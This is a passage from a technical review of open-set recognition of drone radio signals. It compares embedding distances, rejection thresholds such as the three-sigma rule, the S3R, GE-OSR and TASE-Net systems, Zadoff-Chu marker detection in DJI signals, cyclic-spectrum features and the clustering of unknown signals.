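Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance $\lVert z - \mu \rVert$. Cosine distance compares only directions from the origin:

$$d_{\cos}(z,\mu) = 1 - \frac{z\cdot\mu}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how far the class spreads in each direction, as recorded in its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d_M(z,\mu) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

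Suppose type A's embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis distance from type A's centre to a point $(x, y)$ is then $\sqrt{((x-10)/3)^2 + y^2}$. The table gives this distance for four signals.

| Position | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (10, 4) | 4.0 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
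| (7, 7) | 7.6 | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| (100, 0) | 90 | 0 | 30 |

The signal at (4, 0) lies two standard deviations from the centre, which is unremarkable for type A, and the one at (10, 4) lies four standard deviations away. But the second signal is closer to the centre in Euclidean distance, so any Euclidean limit that accepts the first also accepts the second.

Cosine distance treats the signal at (100, 0) as a perfect match for type A because it lies in exactly the same direction. It accepts signals in a cone that extends without limit, whereas the other two distances enclose a finite area. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which tends to be smaller for unknown inputs and which the maximum logit score uses. One advantage is that each class needs only a direction, while a Mahalanobis distance for embeddings of 128 numbers needs a covariance matrix with 8,256 separate entries for every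 class.

### S3R

S3R (signal semantic-based open-set recognition) is the usual point of comparison for drone signals. Yu, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Open Set Learning for RF-Based Drone Recognition via Signal Semantics* (2024). Yu released the DroneRFb-Spectra dataset in connection with that work, with 14,460 spectrograms of signals from seven brands, recorded in urban surroundings on three radio bands.

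"Semantics" here means the embedding. Liu and colleagues take their encoder, loss and distance from S3R. Dilated convolutions, filters that skip cells to cover a larger area with the same number of weights, extract texture from the spectrogram at several scales. This suits spectrograms because a burst may be a few cells wide and a video block hundreds. A transformer adds the positions of the marks. Open-RFNet later used the same combination.

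The encoder trains on a weighted sum of the compactness term, the separation term and cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues set these weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so most of the weight is on the two terms that arrange the embeddings. After training, the classifier uses each class's mean and covariance matrix to measure a new signal's Mahalanobis distance to that class. It labels the signal unknown if it is an outlier for every class.

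Gao and colleagues object that S3R loses accuracy on known drones in exchange for its ability to reject unknown signals, and their own reproduction confirmed this.

### A limit of three standard deviations

For each class $k$, Liu and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distances of the class's own signals, then set the limit

$$\tau_k = \text{mean}(d_k) + 3\,\text{sd}(d_k).$$

The system assigns a new signal to the nearest known class if its distance from that class is below the class's limit, and otherwise labels it unknown. Each class has its own limit, which is larger for drones with variable signals than for drones with regular ones.

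In the two-dimensional example, if the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the distances have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The limit is 3.22, so the rule accepts the signal at (4, 0) and rejects the one at (10, 4).

Liu and colleagues describe the limit as a 99.7% confidence boundary. The 99.7% figure is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. Only the upper side matters for rejection, so the rule would accept 99.87% of normally distributed distances. The distances in the example are skewed, and the rule accepts 99.44% of type A. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that no more than 10% of values exceed the mean by three standard deviations. The rule therefore limits how many known signals are rejected, provided that new signals follow the same distribution as the ones used to set the limit.

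A rejection limit computed from training signals can be too low. The covariance matrix fits accidental features of those signals, which makes them look closer to the centre than new signals from the same drone. If a class has 500 training signals with exactly Gaussian embeddings of 128 numbers, the limit computed from them is about 13.1. New signals from the same class also lie about 13.1 from the centre on average, so the rule rejects roughly half of them. With 5,000 training signals, it would reject fewer than 0.5%.

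DroneRFb-Spectra has about 600 images per class on average. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, and compact training may concentrate them in fewer directions, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. It could be one reason the reproduced S3R lost more than a fifth of the signals from three DJI drones. Engineers can avoid the problem by computing the limits from held-out signals. Liu and colleagues do not specify which signals they used.

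A drone with several operating modes can cause a different problem, because its embeddings may form separate clusters. Suppose that, along one axis, they cluster around −5 when the drone hovers and around +5 when it flies, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two modes are equally common, the combined embeddings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1, so the three-sigma rule accepts everything between about −15 and +15. A signal at 0 gets the best possible score, although no training signal was near it. Liu and colleagues saw such a split in one of their withheld drones, whose hovering, recording and navigation signals fell into two groups. They say the Gaussian assumption needs further checking in more complex radio environments.

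The paper tests the rule on DroneRFb-Spectra, with 18 known types and six unknown ones. It reports the results as a confusion matrix, which shows how often signals from each class receive each label, and describes the rejection of unknown drones as successful. It gives no overall rejection rate, AUROC or OSCR, and it tests only one choice of unknown types. The results support the rule but can't be compared with those for Open-RFNet or OpenMax.

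### What a limit set on known signals cannot control

Like the softmax and energy thresholds, the three-sigma rule comes from known signals alone, so it contains no information about unknown drones. The next example keeps type A as before and adds an unknown type whose embeddings spread in the same shape around a different centre. The table shows the share of the unknown type's signals that fall inside type A's limit when that limit is three standard deviations and when it is two.

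| Distance from type A's centre to the unknown type's centre | Accepted, limit at 3 sd | Accepted, limit at 2 sd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 85% | 63% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | about 0% | about 0% |

The known rejection rate is 0.6% throughout the middle column and 3.7% throughout the last. An engineer with only type A recordings can see these two rates but cannot tell which row describes the next new drone. Tightening the limit helps in the middle rows, where the two types partly overlap, but does little in the first row and is unnecessary in the last.

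Liu and colleagues call their rule parameter-free, but the factor of three is a choice, and the table shows the resulting trade-off. Which row applies depends on the encoder and on how different the new drone is from the known ones.

### GE-OSR: learned class vectors and an energy limit

S3R and OpenMax compute class means after training. In *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead make the class centres part of the network. Their system, GE-OSR (geometry-energy open-set recognition), takes raw IQ samples rather than a spectrogram. Each input is a slice of 4,096 complex samples (136 microseconds).

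One branch of the network extracts patterns over time. Another applies a Fourier transform, keeps the magnitudes and summarises the whole spectrum. This summary sets a scale and a shift for each channel of the time features, so the spectrum adjusts those features without adding a second full set. Blocks that run convolution and self-attention side by side then produce the embedding. The network has 57,000 parameters, against 206 million for Open-RFNet, and takes 0.9 ms per slice on a laptop GPU and 10.9 ms on the CPU.

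GE-OSR scales every embedding to length 1, so only its direction counts. Each known class $k$ has a vector $c_k$, also of length 1, which starts in a random direction and moves during training. Writing $s_{ik}$ for the cosine similarity between signal $i$ and class vector $k$, the two loss terms for a class are

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y_i = k} e^{-\alpha(s_{ik} - \delta)}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{inter}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y_i \neq k} e^{\alpha(s_{ik} + \delta)}\Big),$$

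with $\alpha = 32$ and $\delta = 0.1$. For a single signal, a similarity of 0.05 to its own class vector gives a pulling loss of 1.78, and a similarity of 0.3 gives only 0.002. The pull therefore almost vanishes while the signal is still 73 degrees away from its class vector, so these terms alone would allow loose clusters.

The energy term tightens them. With $D_k = 1 - s_k$ as the cosine distance to class vector $k$, the energy of a signal is

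$$E = -\frac{1}{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-T D_k}, \qquad T = 10.$$

This is the energy score from the earlier section, with distances in place of logits. It behaves like a smoothed version of the smallest distance. A signal at distances (0.05, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1) from four class vectors has an energy of 0.05, and one at (0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.2) has an energy of 0.49.

Training penalises the squared difference between each known signal's energy and a target of −0.1. A signal that coincides with its own class vector and is at right angles to the other three has an energy of almost exactly 0. Because the target is lower, the penalty never quite disappears and keeps pulling signals towards their class vectors.

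Long and colleagues train only on known signals, so their energy loss does not directly push unknown signals towards high energy, although they write that training does this. An unknown signal gets a high energy only if the network happens to place it away from every class vector. They acknowledge that the system may fail to identify signals completely different from all known classes. This is plausible because cosine distance compares only direction, and the vector for a very different signal may still point towards a known class.

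### A threshold from running statistics

During training, GE-OSR tracks the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the energies of known signals. After each batch it moves both a small step towards the batch's own values, which smooths out the noise between batches. The rejection threshold is

$$\tau = \mu_t + \beta\sigma_t, \qquad \beta = 0.2.$$

GE-OSR rejected or misnamed only 6% of known signals in the test, whereas a limit 0.2 standard deviations above the mean would reject 42% if energies followed a normal distribution. The energies must therefore be far from normal, probably with most clustered at the low end and a few very high values inflating the standard deviation. The running averages may also retain large values from earlier in training. Either way, $\beta$ does not correspond to a fixed rejection rate, unlike the factor of three in Liu and colleagues' rule, so anyone retraining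 GE-OSR on other drones would have to measure the rejection rate for known signals again.

Long and colleagues describe the threshold as adaptive and warn that it can react slowly when radio conditions change quickly, but their system diagram shows it as fixed once training ends. A sensor that kept updating the threshold in the field would need to identify which incoming signals came from known drones. If it mistook a run of unknown signals for known ones, the mean energy would rise and the threshold would loosen, causing the sensor to accept more unknown signals.

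### Testing GE-OSR on ten units of one drone model

All ten classes in GE-OSR's test are individual DJI Phantom 4 RTK drones. Long and colleagues recorded their video links indoors at 5.8 GHz while every drone transmitted the same stored images, so the image content could not distinguish one drone from another. They recorded each drone in four sessions and kept 500 slices from each. The remaining differences came from the hardware, such as small errors in carrier frequency and unequal strength in the I and Q channels.

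Four units served as known classes and up to six as unknown classes, at an SNR of 0 dB (equal signal and noise power). The table gives results on a 100-point scale.

| Method | AUROC, 1 unknown unit | AUROC, 6 unknown units | OSCR, 1 unknown unit | OSCR, 6 unknown units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 97.21 | 87.81 | 95.38 | 84.57 |
| ARPL | 97.57 | 90.18 | 97.08 | 89.37 |
| S3R | 97.67 | 93.82 | 97.00 | 93.02 |
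| GE-OSR | 98.26 | 96.62 | 97.26 | 95.98 |

When one unit is unknown, GE-OSR's lead over S3R is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When six are unknown, GE-OSR leads by 2.8 points in AUROC and 3.0 in OSCR, about two to three times that variation. S3R may have been at a disadvantage because it relies on the shapes of marks in a spectrogram, and a 136-microsecond slice of a continuous video link contains little except an even band.

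Long and colleagues attribute the decline in AUROC from left to right to the growing number of unknown classes. But when each unknown class contributes the same number of signals, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each class, so adding a class lowers it only if that class is harder than the earlier ones were on average. The decline therefore suggests that the units added later resembled the known ones more closely, and that GE-OSR distinguished those units from the known ones better than OpenMax did.

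At its own threshold, GE-OSR identified 94.00% of known signals correctly and rejected 98.83% of unknown ones. Most of its errors on known signals came from the drone labelled UAV2, whose signals it rejected about 22% of the time. A 20% test share of 500 slices gives 100 slices per known drone. On that count, the system made 24 errors on known signals, of which 22 were rejected UAV2 slices and two came from the 300 slices of the other three drones.

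The system also assigned nearly all the unknown signals it wrongly accepted to UAV2. GE-OSR uses one threshold for every class. A looser threshold for UAV2 alone, as in the three-sigma rule, would recover the UAV2 signals that were wrongly rejected but would also let in more unknown ones. UAV2's embeddings overlap with those of some unknown units, and only a better encoder could separate them.

The encoder also produced most of the improvement. Long and colleagues started from a reduced version of the system with an AUROC of 70.09. Adding the encoder branch that adjusts time features by the spectrum raised it to 86.38, adding the class vectors and their loss raised it to 91.22, and adding the energy loss raised it to 96.62. Each part's share of the gain may depend on the order in which they were added.

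This test does not measure how well a sensor recognizes new drone types, because a sensor that names types should accept an eleventh Phantom 4 RTK. A new protocol might be easier to reject, since it should differ far more from the known signals than another unit of the same model does. The test provides no evidence on this because every signal in it used DJI's OcuSync 2.0 protocol.

Another doubt is whether Long and colleagues kept each recording session within a single set when they divided the known signals 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets, since they do not mention doing so. If each session contributed to all three sets, the network could have trained on signals recorded under the same conditions as the test signals. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's base-station experiments showed how much a change of day can affect recognition of individual transmitters.

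### Two different views of the same signal

An encoder that relies on a single feature, such as burst width, cannot distinguish a new drone from a known one with the same burst width. In *Contrasting Time-Frequency Representations for Unknown Waveform Detection*, Wei, Saha and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by making the network learn two distinct sets of features. Their work concerns communication signals in general.

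Classifiers were first trained on either the time samples or their Fourier transform. On Wi-Fi, LTE (4G mobile) and Bluetooth signals, the Fourier transform gave better results. On Zigbee (a low-power link for sensors), LTE and an older form of Wi-Fi called DSSS, the time samples gave high accuracy. An engineer who chooses one input cannot know whether it will suit the next unknown signal.

One system runs two small networks side by side, one for the time view of a signal and the other for the frequency view. Each network produces a feature vector for every known class and averages it into a logit. The loss combines cross-entropy on the time logits, the frequency logits and their average with the cosine similarity between the time and frequency feature vectors. Reducing that similarity is meant to keep the two sets of features different. An unknown signal might match a known class in one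 view but is less likely to match it in both.

The cosine term only weakly ensures that the two vectors carry different information. Wei and colleagues aim for a similarity of 0, but the loss as printed is lowest at −1, where the vectors point in exactly opposite directions and carry the same information. The vectors cannot be exactly opposite for the correct class, because both networks must give it a high logit. Even vectors with zero similarity can hold the same numbers in a different order.

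Wei and colleagues score each signal by the largest of its averaged logits, as in the maximum logit method, and use no distance for rejection. To set the threshold, they use Zigbee as a stand-in for unknown signals and choose the value that maximises Youden's index, which is the share of known signals accepted plus the share of unknown signals rejected, minus 1. The index reached 0.83. It treats rejecting a known signal and accepting an unknown one as equally serious. In the invented test from the first section, the strict setting (70% and 90%) and the moderate one (90% and 70%) therefore both score 0.6, although an operator guarding a site would hardly consider them equally good.

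Wei and colleagues trained on simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and Bluetooth signals and tested on DSSS as the unknown, at SNRs from −10 to 25 dB. The cosine term raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10% over the same network without it. The improvement was 20% over frequency features alone and 30% over time features alone.

The ROC curves were nearly the same with and without the cosine term, so the term hardly improved the ranking of known and unknown signals. Part of the F1 gain may come from where the threshold was set. At that threshold, the system rejected more than 94% of both Zigbee and DSSS signals. It recognised the three known waveforms 80.6%, 84.9% and 95.9% of the time, missing them most often at very low SNR.

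Setting a threshold with a stand-in lets an engineer measure how often unknowns are wrongly accepted, at least for signals like the stand-in, which the three-sigma rule does not. Zigbee was a favourable stand-in for DSSS because both spread each bit over a fast sequence of pulses on a single carrier, and none of the three known waveforms does. For a drone sensor, the equivalent would be to set the threshold with one maker's frequency-hopping controller and test it with another's.

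## Adding knowledge of the radio protocol

The methods so far learn about drones only from recordings. For some drones, engineers also know the radio protocol, because the manufacturer has published it or researchers have worked it out from captured signals. A sensor can then search for a pattern that the protocol requires.

A receiver has to find the exact start of a transmission before it can read any data. Many protocols therefore make the transmitter send a fixed sequence, called a synchronisation marker, that the receiver has stored. A counter-drone sensor with a copy of the marker can look for it too.

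### Zadoff-Chu sequences

Many DJI links use Zadoff-Chu sequences as markers. Andrews (2022), in *A Primer on Zadoff-Chu Sequences*, traces them to a patent application that Zadoff filed in 1957 and a paper that Chu published in 1972. A sequence has an odd length $L$ and a root $u$ between 1 and $L-1$:

$$z_u[n] = \exp\left(-j\pi u\,\frac{n(n+1)}{L}\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, L-1.$$

Every value has magnitude 1, and only the phase changes. For $L = 5$ and $u = 1$ the phases are 0°, −72°, −216°, −72° and 0°.

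To test for a marker, a sensor multiplies the received values by the complex conjugates of the stored ones and adds the products, an operation called correlation. When two copies of the five-value sequence line up, every product is 1 and the sum is 5. If one copy is shifted by two places, with values that pass the end returning to the start, the sum is $1 + 2\cos 72° + 2\cos 216° = 0$. The other shifts also give 0. If the received sequence has the same length but root 4, the sum has magnitude $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ at every shift.

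In general, the sum is $L$ when the sequences line up and 0 otherwise. For two different roots, it is $\sqrt{L}$ if $L$ is prime. With $L = 601$, the wrong root produces 4% of the right root's peak, so a sensor can tell the roots apart. *Mathematical Properties of the Zadoff-Chu Sequences* (Gregoratti, Arteaga and Broquetas, 2023) proves these properties and shows that they weaken for the continuous signals that real transmitters send. For those signals, the sum is not exactly 0 between whole-step shifts, but the main peak is still well above the others.

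### Why correlation finds a marker in noise

Suppose the marker lasts $N$ samples. When the stored copy lines up with it, the signal's contributions all have the same phase, so the power of their sum grows as $N^2$. The noise contributions have random phases, so the power of their sum grows only as $N$. Correlation therefore improves the SNR by a factor of $N$.

Correlating the received signal with a known marker of 1,024 samples gains 30 dB. At an SNR of −15 dB, the signal has about 3% of the noise power, but after correlation its peak is about 32 times the average noise power. Gaussian noise exceeds $T$ times its average power with probability $e^{-T}$. With a threshold of $T = 20$, a sensor taking 15.36 million samples a second would see a false peak from noise about twice a minute and would find about 96% of the markers at this SNR. An engineer can calculate the false-peak rate without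 recordings of any drone, although other emitters may add false peaks.

The calculation assumes that the transmitter and receiver use the same carrier frequency. If their frequencies differ by 7.5 kHz, which is half the spacing between carriers in DJI's signals, the peak's power falls to about 41%. The marker in the example would then usually fall below the threshold. A clock error of 3 parts per million is enough to cause this at 2.4 GHz. One remedy is to correlate the received signal with copies of the marker shifted to different frequencies. *Pilots and Other Predictable Elements of the Starlink Ku-Band Downlink* (2026) uses a similar method to find satellite frames, adjusting the stored copy for the satellite's motion.

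### Markers in DJI signals

Many DJI drones broadcast short identification bursts alongside their control and video links. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) explains how to find and decode these bursts with inexpensive radio equipment. A burst usually contains nine OFDM symbols. The fourth and sixth carry Zadoff-Chu sequences of length 601, with roots 600 and 147 respectively. To find a burst, the software generates the first sequence, drops its middle value, places the other 600 values on the data carriers and converts the result into 1,024 time samples. It then correlates these samples with the recording, takes the highest peak and counts back to the start of the burst. The decoded burst can include the drone's serial number, so a sensor in range may not need a classifier.

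This works only for drones that use DJI's OcuSync protocol. Bender notes that the older Spark and Mavic Air use a form of Wi-Fi, and older Phantom, Inspire and Matrice models use Lightbridge.

The video links of some DJI drones also contain Zadoff-Chu sequences. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Drone Remote Identification Based on Zadoff-Chu Sequences and Time-Frequency Images*, worked out the sequences for eight DJI types in DroneRFa. For the Mini 3 Pro, they measured the signal's bandwidth, about 18 MHz, and then correlated the signal with a delayed copy of itself. An OFDM transmitter begins each symbol with a cyclic prefix, a copy of the symbol's last part, so this correlation peaks when the delay equals the symbol's length without the prefix. The two measurements imply 2,048 carriers spaced 15 kHz apart, of which 1,201 are in the occupied band. The sequence length is therefore 1,201,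 with 1,200 possible roots.

The team then trained networks to classify signals as one of the eight drone types or background. Averaged over SNRs from −15 to 15 dB, accuracy was 90.55% with the marker correlations alone, 94.91% with the spectrogram alone and 97.28% with both. The markers worked better on weak signals and the spectrogram on strong ones. These tests included no unknown drones.

A marker identifies a drone's protocol family more reliably than its model. Li and colleagues (2026) report that a drone type may use several roots or none, and that several types may share the less common roots. Some frames also lack the marker at the start.

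### Hidden repetition and the cyclic spectrum

Cyclic-spectrum analysis requires only that a signal repeat some structure at a steady rate, as most digital signals do, whereas a marker test requires the exact sequence. *Signal Structure of the Starlink Ku-Band Downlink* (2022) explains that this repetition is especially strong in OFDM because of the cyclic prefix. Multiplying each sample by the conjugate of the sample one symbol body later gives a product that averages to zero except during the prefixes, so the average rises and falls once per symbol.

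The cyclic autocorrelation measures this rhythm for a delay $\tau$ and a repetition rate $\alpha$, and a Fourier transform over the delay gives the cyclic spectrum:

$$R^{\alpha}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T_0}\int_{-T_0/2}^{T_0/2} \mathbb{E}\big[r(t+\tfrac{\tau}{2})\,r^*(t-\tfrac{\tau}{2})\big]e^{-j2\pi\alpha t}\,dt, \qquad S^{\alpha}(f) = \int R^{\alpha}(\tau)\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau}\,d\tau.$$

Here $r$ is the received signal, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $T_0$ is the repetition period. Steady noise has no periodic pattern, so over a long recording it contributes only at $\alpha = 0$.

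Most symbols in Bender's DJI bursts last 1,096 samples, so they repeat at 14 kHz. Common forms of Wi-Fi send a symbol every 4 microseconds, a rate of 250 kHz. So although blocks of DJI video and Wi-Fi can look alike in a spectrogram, they appear at very different values of $\alpha$. However, the 14 kHz line would not distinguish a DJI drone from a 4G phone, because 4G normally uses the same symbol rate.

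This approach suits unknown drones because a new protocol with a different symbol rate would produce lines in new places. *Spectrum Sensing and Signal Identification with Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the method finds such periodicities without prior information about the signal, but requires a relatively large amount of computation.

*TASE-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the cyclic spectrum to drones, including types absent from training and types with few recordings. The system first selects pieces of the signal by their ratio of energy to spectral entropy. Spectral entropy is high when power is spread evenly over all frequencies, as in noise, and low when it is concentrated. The ratio favours strong, concentrated signals, whereas Gao and colleagues' filter for quiet pieces uses power alone. The system then computes cyclic spectra for the selected pieces and arranges them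 into inputs that the team calls "cyclic paw prints".

TASE-Net combines a residual network with a transformer and squeeze-and-excitation layers, which learn how much weight to give each feature channel. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping Gaussian clusters, helps detect unknown classes. Several clusters could suit a drone whose hovering and flying signals form separate groups. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, TASE-Net greatly outperforms other deep-learning methods in simulations. A related paper, *Radio-Frequency-Based Unmanned-Aerial-Vehicle Identification Using Cyclic-Paw-Print* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of input with an ordinary ResNet-18 to identify drones, without an "unknown" option.

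Cyclic features are at a disadvantage at long range because prefix correlation compares the noisy signal with another noisy part of itself, whereas a marker test compares it with a clean copy of the marker. At −15 dB, matching the peak from one 1,024-sample marker would take the prefixes of about 480 symbols, or 34 ms of continuous transmission. In Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, a network that used prefix correlations also did worse than the marker network, and only slightly better than one that used raw IQ samples.

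### Combining markers with a spectrogram

Li and colleagues' 2026 paper extends the team's earlier system to detect unseen types. The system has two inputs, and the first is a spectrogram. To make the second, the system joins 20 random pieces of the recording, each 50,000 samples long, and correlates the result with nine stored Zadoff-Chu sequences. It then keeps the largest of every 100 consecutive values, which leaves nine rows of 10,000 values. A drone that uses one of the sequences produces regular peaks in the matching row.

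Separate branches of the network turn the two inputs into feature grids of the same size. The network then combines them in stages:

- **Interaction.** Each branch computes weights between 0 and 1 from the averages and maxima of both grids. It uses them to strengthen some of its own features and to add some from the other branch.
- **Fusion.** The network merges the features within each branch, then lets each branch attend to the other and produces a single grid.
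- **Weighting.** The network gives more weight to the cells and channels that best separate the known drone types.

For the last stage, the network calculates the average value of each known class at each cell of the grid. It then computes a score

$$W = \alpha S - (1-\alpha)V,$$

where $S$ is the average similarity between classes, $V$ is the variance between them and $\alpha$ is a learned balance, unrelated to the repetition rate above. A low score leads to a high weight. If three drone types average 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at one cell, the variance is 0.107, and the cell gets more weight than one where all three average 0.2. Cosine similarity, the measure used for $S$, can only be 1 or −1 when it compares two single numbers, as in the printed formula for cells. The variance therefore probably does most of the work there.

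This weighting can make new drones harder to recognize as new. Suppose every known type averages 0.2 at some cell and a new drone measures 0.9. That cell provides the best evidence that the drone is new, but it gets little weight because it does not help separate the known types.

A softmax function produces the final answer, and the system uses its output to decide whether the signal is unknown. Li and colleagues do not report the threshold or the share of known signals that the system wrongly rejects.

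### Results

The table's values are averages over SNRs from −15 to 15 dB on DroneRFa. The last column is probably the unknown rejection rate for a single unseen type, since 13.62% would be far worse than guessing if the column were accuracy on an even mix of known and unseen signals.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection of the unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IQ samples | 66.77% | 13.62% |
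| Marker correlations | 80.05% | 22.55% |
| Spectrogram | 88.71% | 42.90% |
| Both inputs, features simply joined | 92.07% | 53.01% |
| Fusion, with reconstruction error | 93.17% | 59.66% |
| Fusion, with a learned confidence score | 93.37% | 62.71% |
| Fusion, with channel weights | 94.37% | 70.56% |
| Fusion, with cell weights | 95.01% | 73.31% |
| Full method | 96.18% | 78.80% |

Adding the marker correlations to the spectrogram raised detection by about 10 percentage points, and the more elaborate fusion and weighting raised it by another 26. The marker correlations alone were poor at detecting the unseen type, so most of the improvement seems to come from how the network combines and weights the features.

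The abstract claims a 7.5% improvement over existing algorithms in detecting unseen signals. This is a relative increase, from 73.31% to 78.80% (5.5 points), and the 73.31% comes from the team's own method with one part removed. The comparison does not include OpenMax or S3R. The rate of wrongly rejected known signals is also missing, so it is unclear whether the methods were equally strict about accepting a signal as known.

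### How new was the unseen drone?

The unseen type in this test is a hand-assembled drone with DJI communication modules. Its protocol was already familiar, so the test measures how well the system notices a new aircraft with a known kind of radio. This is hard, and 78.80% may be a respectable result. But the test does not show that the system can detect a new protocol, which is the main reason Li and colleagues give for including the spectrogram. With only one unseen type, the network may also have detected something particular to that drone's recordings, such as the background noise that day.

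The tests on RFUAV address the claim more directly. Li and colleagues evaluated six drone types there and report an average detection accuracy of at least 81.86% for drones that do not use Zadoff-Chu sequences. The RFUAV types they tested include Futaba, FlySky and Skydroid models, whose links are probably much less like DJI's. However, they give no false-alarm rate for this result either. If the known signals came from DroneRFa and the unseen ones from RFUAV, the network might partly have been detecting a change of receiver or location.

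Identification was much worse when buildings stood between the drone and the receiver. On *DroneRFb-DIR*, a dataset of 18 drones of six types, the average of accuracy, precision and recall was 73.34% without line of sight. Li and colleagues say the figure was 28% higher with line of sight, which must be a relative difference and implies about 94%. Signals were 20 dB weaker on average without line of sight. These figures are for identification, so they do not show how often the system would detect a drone behind a building if that drone was absent from its training data.

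### How long was each recording?

Li and colleagues tested four recording lengths, which they label 10, 20, 50 and 100 ms and report as 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million samples. At their stated rate of 100 million samples a second, these recordings would last 1, 2, 5 and 10 ms.

The times are probably right. The marker input needs 20 separate pieces of 50,000 samples, or 1 million samples, which is more than the three shorter recordings would contain at the stated counts. The team's 2025 paper also equates 100 ms with 10 million samples. However, the 2026 paper says the team chose 1 million samples over 10 million because the shorter recording preserves more detail within each frame.

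Anyone rebuilding the system needs to know which is correct. In an image 224 columns wide, a 0.6 ms control burst from the Mini 3 Pro covers about 13 columns if the recording lasts 10 ms, but only one or two if it lasts 100 ms. The longer recording would contain about 20 of these bursts instead of two, so it would show their timing pattern much more clearly. Li and colleagues found that the longest recording improved identification accuracy by 8% over the next longest, but the time to compute the features rose from 4 to 6 ms.

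### What a missing marker means

A marker test gives strong evidence when it succeeds. When it fails, the signal may come from a new protocol, but it may also be too weak, or the recording may have missed the part of the frame that contains the marker. It might also come from a Wi-Fi router. The spectrogram helps to separate these cases:

| Marker | Spectrogram | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
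| Found | Matches a known type | A known drone, or another transmitter replaying its signal |
| Found | Unfamiliar | A new model or self-built drone with a familiar radio |
| Not found | Matches a type that uses the marker | A weak or incomplete recording, or a similar protocol |
| Not found | Unfamiliar | A new protocol, or a device that is not a drone |

Li and colleagues' network combines the two kinds of evidence into one answer, so it labels both the second and fourth rows "unknown". If the sensor also displayed the marker result, the operator could see that the unfamiliar drone in the second row uses a known protocol.

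A marker does not prove which aircraft sent it. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026) considers an illegal drone that hides its intrusion by recording and replaying another drone's identification frames, including their Zadoff-Chu sequences. The proposed defence estimates the transmitter's motion and checks it for consistency. Andrews notes that 4G and 5G phones also use Zadoff-Chu sequences when they first contact a network, usually with lengths of 839 or 139, so a drone sensor must match the exact length and root.

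Other drone links have different markers. *A Passive Software-Radio Ground Station for 433 MHz UAV Telemetry by Bandpass* (2026) decodes telemetry from radios that run the open-source SiK firmware. These radios send a documented 16-bit synchronisation word, and their messages end with a 16-bit checksum. Random bits match the synchronisation word about once in 65,536 positions, and the checksum would remove nearly all false matches. A sensor could search for LoRa chirps to detect the ExpressLRS controller that Dudarek recorded, but some utility meters and weather sensors also use LoRa.

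Each protocol needs its own test, and engineers have to work out the protocol's marker before a sensor can look for it. When Russia fitted its Shahed drones with a modem from another maker, a test for the old modem's marker would probably have failed, and engineers would have had to study a captured example to write a new one. A firmware update that changed the root of a Zadoff-Chu sequence would also make the test fail for a drone already in the library.

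## Grouping rejected signals and learning new classes

Rejecting a signal as unknown does not change the classifier, so the sensor will reject the same drone again the next time it appears. To learn the drone as a new class, the system has to store rejected signals, group similar ones, get a label for each group and update the classifier. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defined this cycle formally and assumed that people would supply the labels.

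Grouping the signals first saves much of the labelling work because a person can label many signals at once. In *Semi-Supervised Radio Signal Identification* (2016), most groups corresponded to a single modulation type, though some types were spread over several groups.

Liu and colleagues built the whole cycle for drones. Their system rejects signals with the three-sigma rule, stores the rejected embeddings in a buffer and starts grouping them once the buffer reaches a set size. They tested it on the same 18 known and six unknown drone types used to test the rejection rule.

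### K-means and Gaussian mixtures

Clustering divides unlabelled data into groups of similar items. K-means starts with $k$ centres, assigns every signal to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its signals and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A Gaussian mixture also estimates how far each cluster spreads in each direction and gives every signal a probability of belonging to each cluster.

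K-means and a Gaussian mixture can disagree about elongated clusters. In the earlier example, type A is centred at (10, 0) with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If a second, equally common type is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, K-means would assign a signal at (4, 0) to the second type because its centre is closer. A Gaussian mixture would assign the signal to type A with a probability of 99%, because it lies two standard deviations from type A's centre and four from the other.

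This flexibility requires more data. Liu and colleagues compress each embedding to at most 64 numbers before clustering, but a full covariance matrix still has up to 2,080 separate entries to estimate for each cluster.

They compared the methods by purity, the share of signals that belong to the most common true type in their cluster:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_c n_{jc},$$

where $n_{jc}$ is the number of signals of type $c$ in cluster $j$ and $N$ is the total. K-means reached 0.921 and the Gaussian mixture 0.906. Since the encoder was trained to make each type compact, most clusters were probably round enough for K-means.

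### Choosing the number of clusters

Neither method determines $k$ by itself, and a sensor cannot know how many new drone types are in its buffer. Liu and colleagues run both methods for a range of values and score each result with

$$Q(k) = 0.4\,S + 0.3\,\frac{CH}{1000} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{1+DB} + 0.1\,V.$$

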